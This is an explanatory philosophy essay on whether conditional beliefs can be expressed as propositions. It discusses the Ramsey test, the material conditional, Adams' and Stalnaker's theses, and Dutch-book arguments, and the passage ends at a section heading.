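# Can a conditional belief be expressed as a proposition? Adams' thesis and the probability of conditionals

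## What is a conditional belief, and what would it take for a proposition to capture it?

A conditional belief is a belief that one thing holds on the supposition that another does. Someone who believes that Bob is home if Ann is out may have no opinion about where Ann is. English speakers usually express such beliefs with conditionals of the form "if A, B", in which A is the antecedent and B the consequent. Philosophers commonly treat ordinary belief as an attitude towards a proposition, a content that is either true or false. On this account, to believe that Bob is home is to take that proposition to be true. Since the 1970s, a series of proofs has made it hard to defend the natural extension of this account to conditional belief, on which the person takes a further proposition to be true, the proposition that Bob is home if Ann is out. Philosophers still do not agree on what should replace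 that extension.

Conditionals come in two families, which the American philosopher Ernest Adams separated in 1970 with a pair of examples:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that somebody killed Kennedy should accept the first sentence. The second requires something like a backup gunman, so a person who thinks that Oswald acted alone will reject it. Sentences like the first are indicative conditionals, and sentences like the second are counterfactuals. The two kinds are related. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), Dorothy Edgington imagines a speaker who warns "If you go in you will get hurt". The roof then falls on the empty room, and the speaker claims vindication by saying "if you had gone in you would have got hurt". Philosophers also dispute how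 to classify conditionals about the future. Mellor (1993), in *How to Believe a Conditional*, groups "If Oswald doesn't kill Kennedy, someone else will" with the counterfactuals, because if the counterfactual is false after the killing, the prediction was false before it. Edgington keeps such sentences with the indicatives. The problem of conditional belief already arises for indicatives about the past, whose classification nobody disputes, and the central theses and proofs in the debate are about indicatives. The indicative "if A, B" is usually written A → B.

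### Worlds, credences and a die

Someone has rolled a fair die and covered it with a cup. Call the roll "low" if it came up 1, 2 or 3, and consider the conditional "if it was low, it was a two".

A possible world is a complete way things might be. A full specification would also settle the weather and the colour of the cup, but here we need only six worlds, one for each number. A proposition is true at some worlds and false at others, so we can represent it by the set of worlds where it is true. "It was low" is the set {1, 2, 3}, "it was a two" is {2}, and "it was even" is {2, 4, 6}. Logical words become operations on sets. "Low and even" is the overlap of {1, 2, 3} and {2, 4, 6}, which is {2}, and "not low" is everything outside {1, 2, 3}.

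A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who knows only that the die is fair has a credence of 1/6 in each world. Her credence in a proposition is the sum of her credences in the worlds where it is true, so her credence in "it was low" is 1/2. Credences that add up in this way, with a total of 1, form a probability function, written P.

What is her credence that it was a two, supposing that it was low? She sets aside worlds 4, 5 and 6. Three equally likely worlds remain, and in one of them the roll was a two, so the answer is 1/3. This is her conditional probability, and for ordinary propositions a ratio gives its value:

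P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not 0.

For the die this is 1/6 divided by 1/2. Worlds where the antecedent is false do not affect the result. With a fair twenty-sided die, for example, the credence that the roll was low would fall from 1/2 to 3/20, but the credence in a two given a low roll would still be 1/3. Textbooks often present the ratio as the definition of conditional probability. Hájek argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that it is not even an adequate analysis, because a person gives some genuine possibilities probability zero or no definite probability. The die case has neither problem, and there the ratio agrees with the result of supposing that the roll was low.

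Conditional probability also supplies the standard rule for learning, called conditionalization. Suppose a reliable friend looks under the cup and reports only that the roll was low. The listener's new credence in each proposition should equal her old credence in it given what she has learned. Her credence in each of worlds 1, 2 and 3 rises to 1/3, and her credence in each of the others falls to 0. Her new credence in a two is therefore 1/3, the same as her old credence in a two given a low roll. If the friend had reported only that the roll was even, her credence in each of worlds 2, 4 and 6 would have risen to 1/3. Her credence in a two given a low roll would then have risen to 1, since two is the only number both low and even. Learning changes conditional credences as well as plain ones, and much of the later difficulty comes from this.

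### Ramsey's footnote

The modern discussion goes back to Frank Ramsey. In a footnote to his 1929 essay *General Propositions and Causality*, he described two people arguing about "If p will q?" when both are unsure whether p is true. He wrote that such people add p "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then debate q from there, which amounts to settling how strongly each of them believes q given p. Philosophers call this procedure the Ramsey test. A person judges "if A, B" by adding A hypothetically to what they believe and then judging B. For the covered die, the test gives "if it was low, it was a two" a degree of belief of 1/3.

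Ramsey had explained "degree of belief in q given p" three years earlier as roughly the odds at which a person would now bet on q, the bet to be valid only if p is true. A bet on a two that lapses if the roll was high is fair at two to one against. Such a bet can be won, lost or called off, whereas a bet on a proposition can only be won or lost. In the footnote, Ramsey likewise writes that the degrees of belief are void if p turns out false. He adds that for someone already certain that p is false, the question means nothing except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. Most readers have stopped before that sentence. Sisti, in *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual*, finds in it the outline of a theory of counterfactuals, and notes that Roderick Chisholm, the first author on conditionals to cite the footnote, applied it to counterfactuals in 1946.

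The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces several quite different theories to these few lines: Robert Stalnaker's possible-world semantics, Adams' probability logic, Peter Gärdenfors' work on belief revision, and accounts with a third truth value. Ramsey wrote about degrees of belief. In his 1968 restatement, Stalnaker asked only whether the consequent is true once one has added the antecedent to one's beliefs. William Harper, who coined the name "Ramsey test" in the 1970s, defined it as the rule that one accepts "if A, B" if and only if the smallest revision of one's beliefs needed to accept A also requires accepting B. On this version, a state of belief is a set of accepted sentences rather than a probability function. The question whether a proposition can capture a conditional belief arises for both probability functions and sets of accepted sentences,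 but the proofs differ.

Harper's wording also makes it easy to confuse supposing p with learning p. Ramsey had warned against this, writing that the degree of belief in q given p is not the degree to which one would believe q on coming to believe p for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) gives the case of a pile of cards with three kings in it, two red and one black. Before drawing, my credence in a red card given a king is 2/3. If I draw a king and look at it, my credence in a red card will be 1 or 0, because I will have seen the colour too. David Lewis gave the example "If Reagan was in the pay of the KGB, we'll never find out". One can believe this firmly, yet learning the antecedent would destroy one's belief in the consequent. A person supposes something within her present state of belief. Supposing agrees with learning only where she learns the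 antecedent and nothing more, as with the friend who reports "low" and keeps the number to himself.

### Two mental states or one?

The conditional belief of the person with the covered die involves two propositions in different roles. She supposes that the roll was low and, under that supposition, assesses the proposition that it was a two. Belief in a conditional would instead be an attitude to a single proposition, low → two, of the same kind as her belief that the die is fair. Leitgeb (2007), in *Beliefs in conditionals vs. conditional beliefs*, draws this distinction and argues from theories of rational belief change that the two mental states are different. The distinction is easy to miss in everyday talk because "she believes that if it was low, it was a two" can describe either state.

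Mellor shows why we cannot simply assume that a conditional belief is a belief in a proposition. He uses the neutral word "acceptance" for whatever state of mind a sincere conditional expresses. What he calls the simple-belief theory holds that to accept "if P, Q" to some degree is to have that same credence in a proposition built from P and Q. This is a claim about what acceptance is, so it would not follow merely from the degree of acceptance always equalling the credence. Mellor compares the gas law, by which the temperature of an ideal gas is proportional to its pressure times its volume. Nobody concludes that temperature is a combination of pressure and volume. But if the measures of two states differ, the states are different. So a proof that the degrees cannot match would refute the simple-belief theory, while a proof that they can would leave it open.

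Mellor holds that accepting "If P, Q" is a disposition to believe Q on coming to believe P. This disposition has two contents, P and Q. Lewis's Reagan example seems to be a counterexample, since someone who accepts that conditional would not believe its consequent on coming to believe its antecedent. But Mellor makes an exception for cases in which believing P would alter the disposition itself, and the example may fall under it. He still thinks that conditionals have truth conditions. He treats whether an "if" sentence can be true as a separate question from whether accepting it is believing a proposition.

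Ramsey thought that two people can argue about a conditional without either of them affirming or denying a proposition. In his example, A expects a stomach-ache if he eats a certain pie, and B thinks he is wrong. Ramsey holds that they differ in how strongly they believe A will get a stomach-ache given that he eats the pie. An older version of *The Logic of Conditionals* quotes his further remark that this is on the face of it no difference of belief in any proposition, since both agree about all the facts. A defender of conditional propositions will answer that they do not agree about all the facts if one of the facts is whether A will get a stomach-ache if he eats the pie. Ramsey's remark puts the burden of proof on the defender but does not settle the matter.

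There are good reasons to look for a proposition that captures a conditional belief, because philosophers use propositions to explain a great deal. On a common account of assertion, a speaker puts forward a proposition and the audience discards the worlds where it is false. People then disagree when one accepts a proposition that another rejects. The usual theory of meaning, as Edgington describes it, derives the truth conditions of a complex sentence from those of its parts, and the usual theory of logic counts an argument as valid when the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. If conditionals have no truth conditions, both theories need a replacement wherever "if" occurs, including in sentences with one conditional inside another, such as Allan Gibbard's "If it broke if it was dropped, it was fragile".

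Learning raises the same problem, since conditionalization requires a proposition. Suppose the friend who has looked under the cup says, "If it was low, it was a two." A listener might take this to mean that the roll was neither a one nor a three. Four worlds then remain, and her credence that the roll was low drops from 1/2 to 1/4. That may seem odd, because the friend appeared to be talking about which low number it was, not whether it was low. But if the sentence expresses no proposition, she can't update on it by conditionalization.

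### What "captured" could mean

The slogan that the probability of a conditional is a conditional probability can express several claims, some much stronger than others. In his Princeton dissertation, *The Conditional Construal of Conditional Probability* (1993), Alan Hájek distinguished four versions and argued that virtually none is tenable. Three readings are enough to address whether a proposition can capture a conditional belief.

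(a) *One proposition fits in every state of belief.* This requires a single set of worlds C such that P(C) = P(B|A) for every probability function P that gives A positive probability. If belief is all-or-nothing, a person would accept C exactly when she accepts B on the supposition of A. In *Probability and Conditionals* (1970), Stalnaker proposed conditional propositions that satisfy the probability equation.

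The die shows how demanding this is. Someone certain that the roll was a two has a conditional credence of 1, so C must be true at world 2. Someone certain of a one or of a three has a conditional credence of 0, so C must be false at worlds 1 and 3. If C is true at all the high worlds, it is the material conditional, "either it was not low or it was a two", and its probability is 2/3. (This answer still has defenders. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) attributes its apparent absurdities to a misreading of sentences that mean "B whenever A".) If C is false at all the high worlds, its probability is 1/6. To have a probability of 1/3, C must be true at exactly one high world, and nothing about the die favours any of the three. Suppose it is world 5, so that C is "it was a two or a five". C then has the right probability at the start, and still does when the listener learns that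 the roll was low. But this candidate fails when she learns instead that the roll was even, because her credence in C is then 1/3, while her credence in a two given a low roll is 1. Worlds that specify more than the number rolled supply many other candidates, but Lewis proved in 1976 that none of them fits every state either.

(b) *Each state of belief has some proposition that fits.* Here we first take the state and then look for a proposition, which may differ from state to state. "It was a two or a five" fits the state of someone who knows only that the die is fair, but another proposition must replace it once she learns that the roll was even. A conditional would then resemble a sentence with "I" or "here" in it, whose content depends on who utters it and where. On this reading, having the right probability is not enough. "It was a three or a six" also has a probability of 1/3, but nobody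 would offer it as the content of "if it was low, it was a two". The theory needs a principled rule for getting from the state to the proposition, and it has to explain how two people with different information can disagree about the same conditional.

(c) *A content richer than a set of worlds fits.* Perhaps the content is not simply true or false at each single world. It might take a third value at the high worlds, or be true or false only relative to a pair or a whole sequence of worlds. In *The Subjective Probability of Conditionals and Its Formalizations*, Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz start with a person's non-conditional beliefs in an initial probability space, and compare assigning degrees of belief directly to conditional sentences with treating conditionals as events in a probability space. The second method gives a conditional something like a proposition, though not necessarily a set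 of the original worlds. Because it is easy to construct an abstract object with probability 1/3, how much this method achieves depends on whether the object can also do what people wanted propositions for, in assertion, disagreement, learning and logic.

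## Is a conditional belief just a belief in the material conditional?

There is a strong argument that a conditional belief is a belief in the material conditional, although the covered die seems to refute this. In that example, the material conditional has probability 2/3, while the conditional credence is 1/3. Defenders of the view think that the figure of 1/3 is a misleading guide to what the conditional means. If they are right, someone who believes that Bob is home if Ann is out simply believes that either Ann is not out or Bob is home, and that is the proposition we were looking for.

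The truth of A ⊃ B depends only on the truth of A and of B:

| A | B | A ⊃ B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Gottlob Frege built the material conditional into modern logic in 1879, and logic textbooks still teach it. If the truth of "if A, B" depends only on the truth of A and B, it must have the material conditional's truth table. It must be false when A is true and B is false, or we could not safely infer B from A and "if A, B". For the other three cases, Edgington's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers "If it's a square, it has four sides", said of an unseen figure. This sentence is true whether the figure is a square (A and B are both true), an oblong (only B is true) or a triangle (both are false), so if only the truth of A and B matters, "if A, B" must be true in all three cases.

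The best argument that the truth values of a conditional's parts settle its own truth value starts from how little a person needs to know to accept a conditional. Suppose a bag holds two balls, x and y, and all she knows about their colours is that at least one is red. She may conclude that if x isn't red, y is. She has ruled out only the case in which neither ball is red, which is the one case in which the material conditional "x is not red ⊃ y is red" is false. If the truth of the conditional required something more, such as a link between the two colours or a fact about some other possible world, it could still be false in the cases she hasn't ruled out, and she would not be entitled to her conclusion. In general, "A or B" seems to be enough for "if not A, B". Hardly anyone disputes the reverse inference, so the two appear to be equivalent.

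A common method of proof also leads to the conclusion that "if A, B" follows from the material conditional. To prove "if A, B", a mathematician assumes A and derives B. Suppose we know only that the material conditional is true, meaning it is not the case that A is true and B is false. If we then assume A, B follows, so we have proved "if A, B". Allan Gibbard later reached the same result by considering conditionals inside other conditionals.

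### Unlikely antecedents

The oldest complaint about the material conditional is that a false antecedent is enough to make it true. "If she touched the wire, she got a shock" would be true just because she never touched the wire. A defender can reply that people who are certain she didn't touch it have no use for thoughts that begin "if she touched it", and so have no practice in judging them. This reply has some force, but it doesn't cover conditionals whose antecedents are merely unlikely, which people need all the time. A man leaving on a trip may doubt that he will have to call home and still believe that if he does, he will need the number, not that he will manage without it.

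With uncertain antecedents we can compare the two measures exactly. A ⊃ B is true in two sorts of case that never overlap, those in which A is false and those in which A and B are both true. Its probability is therefore P(not A) + P(A and B). The ratio formula for conditional probability makes P(A and B) equal to P(A)·P(B|A), so

P(A ⊃ B) = P(not A) + P(A)·P(B|A).

If we subtract P(B|A) from both sides and simplify, we get the gap between the two measures:

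P(A ⊃ B) − P(B|A) = P(not A)·P(not B|A).

The probability of the material conditional is never lower than the conditional probability of B given A. The two are equal only when the person is certain of A, or certain of B on the supposition of A. The woman with the bag is certain that y is red on the supposition that x isn't, so for her they are equal. The best argument for the material conditional thus relies on a case in which the two probabilities agree, and we can't use such a case to determine which of them measures her belief.

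Edgington's job-offer example shows that a conditional belief differs from a belief in the material conditional. Someone is 90% certain that Sue will not be offered a job, and thinks it only 10% likely that she will decline if she is. The probability of the material conditional "Sue gets the offer ⊃ she declines" is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 91%, nearly all of which comes from the likelihood that there will be no offer. The material conditional "Sue gets the offer ⊃ she accepts" is even more probable, at 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 99%. These two figures are consistent, since both material conditionals are true if Sue gets no offer. But this person is only 10% confident, not 91%, that Sue will decline if she gets the offer.

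In another of Edgington's examples, some travellers wonder whether the road will be impassable if it snows the night before their trip. They put the probability of snow at 0.5, and the probability of an impassable road given snow at 0.2. The material conditional then has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A better forecast lowers the probability of snow to 0.25 and changes nothing else. The material conditional now has probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the travellers' belief were a belief in this proposition, the better forecast should have made them more confident that the road will be impassable if it snows, even though they have learned nothing about the road, the ploughs or how snow affects them.

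Edgington (1986), in *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, argues that believing "A or B" does not always justify believing "if not A, B". She describes waking up and seeing a fairly reliable clock that says eight, which makes her 90% confident that it is eight o'clock. She must then be at least 90% confident that it is either eight or eleven, but this gives her no reason to think that if it isn't eight, it's eleven. The inference works only when a person has grounds for "A or B" besides her belief in A, as when someone has told her that one or the other is true. Edgington thinks the inference looks valid because people seldom have any reason to consider a disjunction they believe only because they believe A.

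### True but misleading?

Defenders of the material conditional have mostly accepted that people reject conditionals like the one about Sue, and have tried to explain why without giving up their view. In lectures in 1967, Paul Grice appealed to the difference between what is true and what is helpful to say. Suppose someone asks me where John is. I am sure that he is in the pub, and I know that he never goes near libraries, but I answer "He is either in the pub or in the library." My answer is true but misleading, because my hearer will assume that I couldn't be more precise. Grice held that "If he's not in the pub, he's in the library" is equally true and misleading for the same reason. A speaker who believes A ⊃ B only because she disbelieves A should make the stronger statement, "not A".

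Edgington accepts this account of "or" but denies that it applies to "if". She imagines an opinion poll before a British election, in which an honest respondent says only whether he thinks each statement is true. He thinks that Labour won't win. He must then also agree that either Labour won't win or the next government will dismantle the National Health Service, even though it would be odd to volunteer the remark. But he says "no" to "If Labour wins, the next government will dismantle the National Health Service", and this seems consistent. On the material reading, he contradicts himself as plainly as someone who agrees that a thing is red and square but denies that it is red. Rules of conversation cannot explain his answer, because he is only reporting whether he thinks the statement is true.

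Frank Jackson, who defends the material conditional himself, also found Grice's strategy inadequate. In *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals*, Jackson (1979) compares two remarks that begin "The sun will come up tomorrow". The first continues "but if it doesn't, it won't matter", and the second continues with the claim that if it doesn't, the world will end. On the material reading, both complete remarks are equivalent to their opening words. Neither is stronger, so a preference for stronger statements can't explain why only the second is sensible to say. Jackson also points out that if conversational norms were the full explanation, the truth table for "or" ought to be as controversial as the one for "if", but almost everyone accepts the one for "or".

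### A signal of robustness

Jackson's own explanation uses a notion he calls robustness. A statement is robust with respect to some piece of information if it is highly probable and would remain so given that information. Suppose I read in the paper that a horse called Hyperion won the 4.15. It would be wrong to report that either Hyperion or Hydrogen won. But suppose instead that the print is smudged and I can read only the initial H. I know that these are the only two runners whose names begin with H and that Hydrogen is hopeless, so I am still nearly sure that Hyperion won. The disjunction is now a proper thing to say, because I would still believe it if I learned that Hyperion had lost.

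According to Jackson, "if A, B" is true in the same cases as A ⊃ B, but the word "if" also signals that A ⊃ B is robust with respect to A, meaning that it would remain probable if A were discovered to be true. He compares "but", which signals a contrast without affecting truth. Robustness matters to a hearer who may later discover A, because she can then conclude B only if A ⊃ B is still probable. On the supposition that A is true, A ⊃ B is true just when B is, so P(A ⊃ B|A) equals P(B|A). P(A ⊃ B) is also never lower than P(B|A), so whenever P(B|A) is high, A ⊃ B is both probable and robust. This lets Jackson derive Adams' claim that people are willing to assert a conditional to the extent that P(B|A) is high. In the job case, the material conditional that Sue will decline if she gets an offer is 91% probable, but only 10% probable on the supposition that she gets one, so nobody should assert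 it.

Jackson first explained robustness by what the speaker would still believe if she learned A. Lewis's example about Reagan and the KGB does not fit this account, because a speaker who learned its antecedent would drop the conditional. By 1987 Jackson had simply defined robustness as a high value of P(A ⊃ B|A). This definition covers the Reagan example, but the hearer's need to draw conclusions from new discoveries no longer explains every case.

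A harder problem is that people disagree with the conditionals in question, rather than just declining to assert them. "Even Gödel understood truth-functional logic" is true but absurdly put, and we recognize it as such. Edgington observes that nobody who expects the Republicans to lose regards "If the Republicans win, they will double income tax" as true but badly put. Jackson had already replied to this difficulty by arguing that we sometimes dissent from what a speaker signals, if the signal is closely enough tied to what she says. When someone says seriously "I believe that it will rain tomorrow", we may object because we expect sunshine, without doubting that she believes it. The tie is also close for conditionals, since a high P(B|A) guarantees a high P(A ⊃ B).

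That may account for dissent in conversation, but not for the respondent in Edgington's poll, or for someone who silently thinks it unlikely that Sue would decline. And if a high conditional probability already guarantees a high probability for the material conditional, then the conditional probability is enough to describe the state of mind behind "if A, B". Jackson may still be right about when such sentences are true, but a person's confidence that B if A would not be her confidence in A ⊃ B.

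### A fallible way of judging

Timothy Williamson's defence, first set out in his 2020 book *Suppose and Tell*, deals directly with belief. He agrees that people judge conditionals by supposing the antecedent, but thinks they often get the conditional's probability wrong by doing so. In *Heuristics*, Williamson (2023) treats this procedure, essentially the Ramsey test, as a heuristic that is quick and useful but not always accurate. Visual illusions come from similar shortcuts in the visual system, and we don't revise our geometry to fit them.

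Williamson's main reason for distrusting the rule is that it leads to contradictions. Suppose that a mathematical hypothesis A is inconsistent, though nobody has noticed, so that any statement C follows from it. Then, by the rule, we should accept "if A, C". But "not C" also follows from A, so C is ruled out on the supposition A, and by the rule we should reject "if A, C". Mathematicians avoid this contradiction because they record such a refutation as a proof of "if A, not C" and don't need to negate the conditional itself. One could restrict the rule to antecedents that a person still regards as possible. Williamson answers that a heuristic is useful because it is simple and has no such restrictions. He also gives an argument from probabilities, based on Lewis's proof.

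Since any theory will conflict with some outputs of an inconsistent rule, Williamson looks for the theory that makes best sense of our use of the rule as a whole. If we use the probability of B given A to estimate P(A ⊃ B), the estimate is often too low but never too high. A ⊃ B is the strongest proposition whose probability we never overestimate by supposing A in this way. To see why, consider any proposition X that is false at some world where A ⊃ B is true. If A and B are both true at that world, someone certain that it is the actual world is certain of B given A but gives X credence 0. If A is false there, someone who divides her credence equally between that world and one where A and B are both true is also certain of B given A, but gives X at most 1/2. In both cases, the rule overestimates the probability of X.

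Williamson adds that people accept conditionals on trust, and that the material conditional is easy to pass on because its content does not vary with the speaker's information. He relies on a case in which two competent engineers report opposite conditionals. But testimony can also count against the material reading. In the encyclopedia entry, Edgington imagines a medical expert who tells a patient it is unlikely that, if he gets a certain virus, he will be seriously ill. If this meant the material conditional was improbable, the patient should conclude that he will probably catch the virus, since a material conditional can be improbable only if its antecedent is probable. The expert would then contradict herself by adding that he probably won't catch it.

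The size of the errors is also a problem. Williamson's example is "If Mary's ticket wins, it will lose". Judged by supposition, this has a probability of zero, but as a material conditional it is almost certainly true, because the ticket will almost certainly lose. He grants that the suppositional rule often grossly underestimates the probability of the material conditional, but argues that too much caution may do less harm than too little. Yet in the snow example the error grows from 0.4 to 0.6 when the forecast improves, and Edgington sees no reason for travellers to become more cautious as snow becomes less likely.

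Van Rooij, Krzyżanowska and Douven (2023), in *Williamson's Abductive Case for the Material Conditional Account*, argue that a rule with errors like these is not a reliable heuristic. The chance that any given person will die of exposure to heat or cold is below one in ten thousand. On the material reading, "If Alice gets lost in Death Valley in July, she won't die of heat exposure" is therefore highly probable, because its consequent is. A friend who trusted that figure might give Alice disastrous advice. Medical students learn to consider common illnesses before rare ones, and this heuristic usually brings them close to the right diagnosis. If Williamson is right, supposing the antecedent often takes us far from the right probability, and we are better off for it, as Alice's case shows.

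They add an argument from betting, which we can apply to Sue. Someone with a conditional credence of 10% will think ten cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if "Sue declines if she gets the offer" is true. If that sentence means the material conditional, then by her own probabilities she should expect to lose 81 cents on each such bet she sells. I think this damages Williamson's view less than it seems to, because he can say that she has in mind a bet that is called off if there is no offer, for which ten cents is fair. But then her odds do not measure her confidence in the material conditional.

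Negation is also a problem for the material reading. Malte Willer's review of *Suppose and Tell* compares "It is not the case that if Mary called heads, she won" with "If Mary called heads, she didn't win". The two sound equivalent, and Williamson agrees that people treat them alike. But on the material reading, the first entails that Mary called heads and the second doesn't. Willer objects that a theory of meaning should help explain how speakers draw inferences and judge sentences true or false, and that Williamson's account can't do this when its predictions so regularly conflict with what speakers do. Williamson would say that theorists who try to fit every such judgement are fitting noise. But noise doesn't usually follow a formula, and these judgements follow conditional probability closely enough for Williamson to base his own account of supposing on it.

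### Conditionals that mean "whenever"

*In Defence of the Material Conditional*, by Alexander Gheorghiu, offers a more modest defence, limited to lawlike conditionals such as "If the barometer needle falls, there will be a storm". Low pressure causes both events, and the conditional expresses that the one goes with the other. Gheorghiu distinguishes truth in a theory, which means following from the theory's assumptions, from truth in a model, here meaning truth in one particular situation. The barometer conditional is true in the first sense because it follows from meteorology. A steady needle this morning makes A ⊃ B true of this morning, but it is no reason to accept the law. On this view, "If unicorns exist, then 2 + 2 = 4" sounds absurd because no sensible background theory covers both unicorns and arithmetic, so we fall back on checking the two parts against the facts.

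This works well for the barometer, but there a person believes that A ⊃ B holds in every situation the theory allows, which is much stronger than A ⊃ B. It also doesn't extend to the cases that caused the problem. "If Sue gets the offer, she will decline" is about one job and one decision. The travellers don't think the road is impassable whenever it snows. They think it probably won't be, and they want to know how likely it is this time.

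Anyone who applies the material conditional to these cases too has to accept that people make large, systematic errors when they judge uncertain conditionals. The error equals P(not A)·P(not B|A), so it is greatest where the antecedent is unlikely and people are most confident in rejecting the conditional. Williamson accepts this openly. Jackson seems to have accepted something similar by 1987, when he suggested that people talk as if conditionals expressed propositions whose probabilities were the conditional probabilities, though no such propositions exist. Correcting the error would not obviously help anyone. An employer who corrected it would be 91% confident that Sue will decline the offer if she gets it and 99% confident that she will accept if she gets it, and would still need the conditional probabilities to decide whether the offer was worth making.

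## What does Adams' thesis say, and which inferences does it support?

Ernest Adams proposed in the 1960s that "if" sentences express conditional probabilities, the kind of opinion Sue's employer needs. In terms of belief, Adams' thesis is that a person believes a simple indicative conditional "if A, B" to the degree P(B|A), provided that P(A) is not 0. A conditional is simple if neither A nor B contains another conditional. The thesis doesn't require the conditional to be true or false at any world, so someone can accept the thesis and still deny that the conditional expresses a proposition. Adams later used the thesis to build a logic that tests inferences by probability instead of truth.

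### Several theses under one name

Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, argued that "true" has no clear ordinary sense when applied to conditionals, especially those with false antecedents. He asked instead when a speaker is justified in asserting a conditional, and answered that the speaker must be justified in betting on it. People normally treat a bet on "if A, B" as lapsing when A is false. Adams required the bet to be much more likely to win than to lose, so P(A and B) must be much greater than P(A and not B), which means that P(B|A) must be high. It isn't enough that the bet will probably not lose. In 1965, for example, a bet that the Chinese would grow rice on the moon if they got there first was foolish, even though it was unlikely to lose because it would probably lapse. Requiring that the bet will probably win would be too strict, since A would then have to be probable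 too.

This gives a threshold for assertion. Other versions are graded and equate a conditional's degree of assertability, or acceptability, with P(B|A). Adams (1975), in the chapter *The Indicative Conditional*, assigns probabilities to conditionals themselves. These are not probabilities of being true, whereas for almost all the rest of language, as Hájek (2014) points out, probability is explained in terms of truth.

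The version of the thesis about assertion can fail where the version about belief holds. A ticket in a million-ticket lottery is almost certain to lose, yet it seems wrong to tell its owner flatly that it has lost before anyone has seen the result. *Probability and Assertion* concludes from lotteries that probability does not govern assertion. "If they held the draw this morning, your ticket lost" seems no better, although its conditional probability is 0.999999. The example counts against high conditional probability being sufficient for assertion, but not against the claim about belief, because the speaker is that confident that the ticket lost if the draw has taken place.

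Stalnaker's thesis is stronger than any of these. It holds that A → B expresses a proposition, and that the probability of this proposition is always P(B|A), even when A or B contains another conditional. If believing a conditional is believing that proposition, Stalnaker's thesis implies Adams'. Adams' thesis does not imply Stalnaker's, so a proof that no proposition always has probability P(B|A) would refute Stalnaker's thesis but not Adams'.

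Authors use the names "Adams' thesis" and "Stalnaker's thesis" differently, partly because Adams' own wording changed and partly because the equation P(A → B) = P(B|A) looks the same whether or not its left side is a probability of truth. Bradley, in *Multidimensional Possible-world Semantics for Conditionals*, uses "Adams's Thesis" for the claim about probabilities. Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, calls that claim "the Equation" and keeps Adams' name for the claim about acceptability. Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz (2021), in *Dutch Book against Lewis*, prefer the neutral abbreviation PCCP. They add that Adams' thesis is restricted to simple conditionals, which Adams thought marked a fundamental limit of probability, while Stalnaker's thesis also applies to compounds.

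### Supposing and betting

According to the Ramsey test, people judge "if A, B" by supposing A and judging B on that supposition. If P(B|A) measures their confidence in B on that supposition, then it also measures their confidence in the conditional, as Adams' thesis claims. Sikorski objects that this is no independent support, since the thesis merely restates the test in terms of probability and anyone who doubts one will doubt the other. That seems right. The test explains why P(B|A) should matter, but it can't persuade someone who thinks, like Williamson, that supposing is a fallible way to judge a conditional.

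Alan Hájek has been the most persistent critic of Adams' thesis. In 2007 he and David Chalmers attacked an all-or-nothing version of the Ramsey test, on which a person should accept "if p, q" just when she would accept q if she came to accept p. A reflective person who came to accept p would also accept that she believes p. By this test, she should now accept "if p, I believe p" for every p and, by similar reasoning, "if I believe p, p", so she would have to think herself omniscient and infallible. Leitgeb (2010), in *God − Moore = Ramsey*, agrees that this version is wrong, but replies that a version based on supposing p avoids the problem, because one can suppose that Ann is out without supposing that one believes it. Adams' thesis avoids the problem in the same way, because the probability that I believe p, given p, may be very low.

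Stalnaker treats P(B|A) as an abbreviation for a ratio, so he thinks we need a reason to call it a conditional probability. His reason comes from betting, where a pair of ordinary bets can reproduce any conditional bet. Suppose someone bets a dollar that the covered die shows a two, on condition that the roll was low. At odds of two to one, she gains $2 if it is a two, loses $1 if it is a one or a three, and gets her dollar back if the roll was high.

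She could instead place 50 cents on "it was low and a two", at the fair odds of five to one, and 50 cents on "it was not low", at even odds. If the roll was a two, she gains $2.50 on the first bet and loses 50 cents on the second, for a net gain of $2. If it was a one or a three, she loses both stakes, a total of $1. If it was high, the two bets cancel out. These results match those of the conditional bet. Her credences in two ordinary propositions therefore fix the fair odds for the conditional bet at two to one against, which corresponds to a probability of 1/3.

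A person who departs from these odds can lose money whatever happens. Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz describe an urn with 100 white, 80 green and 20 red balls. The probability that a drawn ball is green, given that it isn't white, is 0.8. Suppose an agent values a one-dollar bet on "if it isn't white, it's green" at 87.5 cents. A bookmaker sells her ten of these bets at that price and pays her 50 cents for a bet that pays him $1 if the ball is white. If the ball is white, she loses 50 cents on that bet and gets her money back on the other ten. If it isn't white, she keeps the 50 cents. Before anyone checks whether the ball is green or red, the bookmaker then sells her ten one-dollar bets on red at 20 cents each, which is now a fair price. If the ball is green, she gains $1.25 on the conditional bets and loses $2 on red. If it is red, she loses $8.75 on the conditional bets and gains $8 on red. Counting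 the 50 cents she kept, she loses 25 cents in both cases.

The argument assumes that the bet on the conditional lapses if the ball is white. A defender of the material conditional will say that a white ball makes the conditional true, so a bet on its truth should pay out and is worth 90 cents. The argument proves the price of a conditional bet, but it doesn't prove that a conditional bet is the right way to bet on a conditional. Adams supported that further claim by relying on how people settle such bets.

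The betting argument is also weaker for compounds of conditionals. McNamara and Zhang, in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, consider a plan to bet on "if it was low, it was a two" if a die roll turns out even. Someone who is already certain that "if it was even, then if it was low, it was a two" will think she can't lose this bet if she gets to make it. But the corresponding pair of ordinary bets could lose her money, so she has reason to deny that the pair is equivalent to the plan. The betting argument therefore supports Adams' thesis better than Stalnaker's.

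### Ordinary judgement and Hájek's challenge

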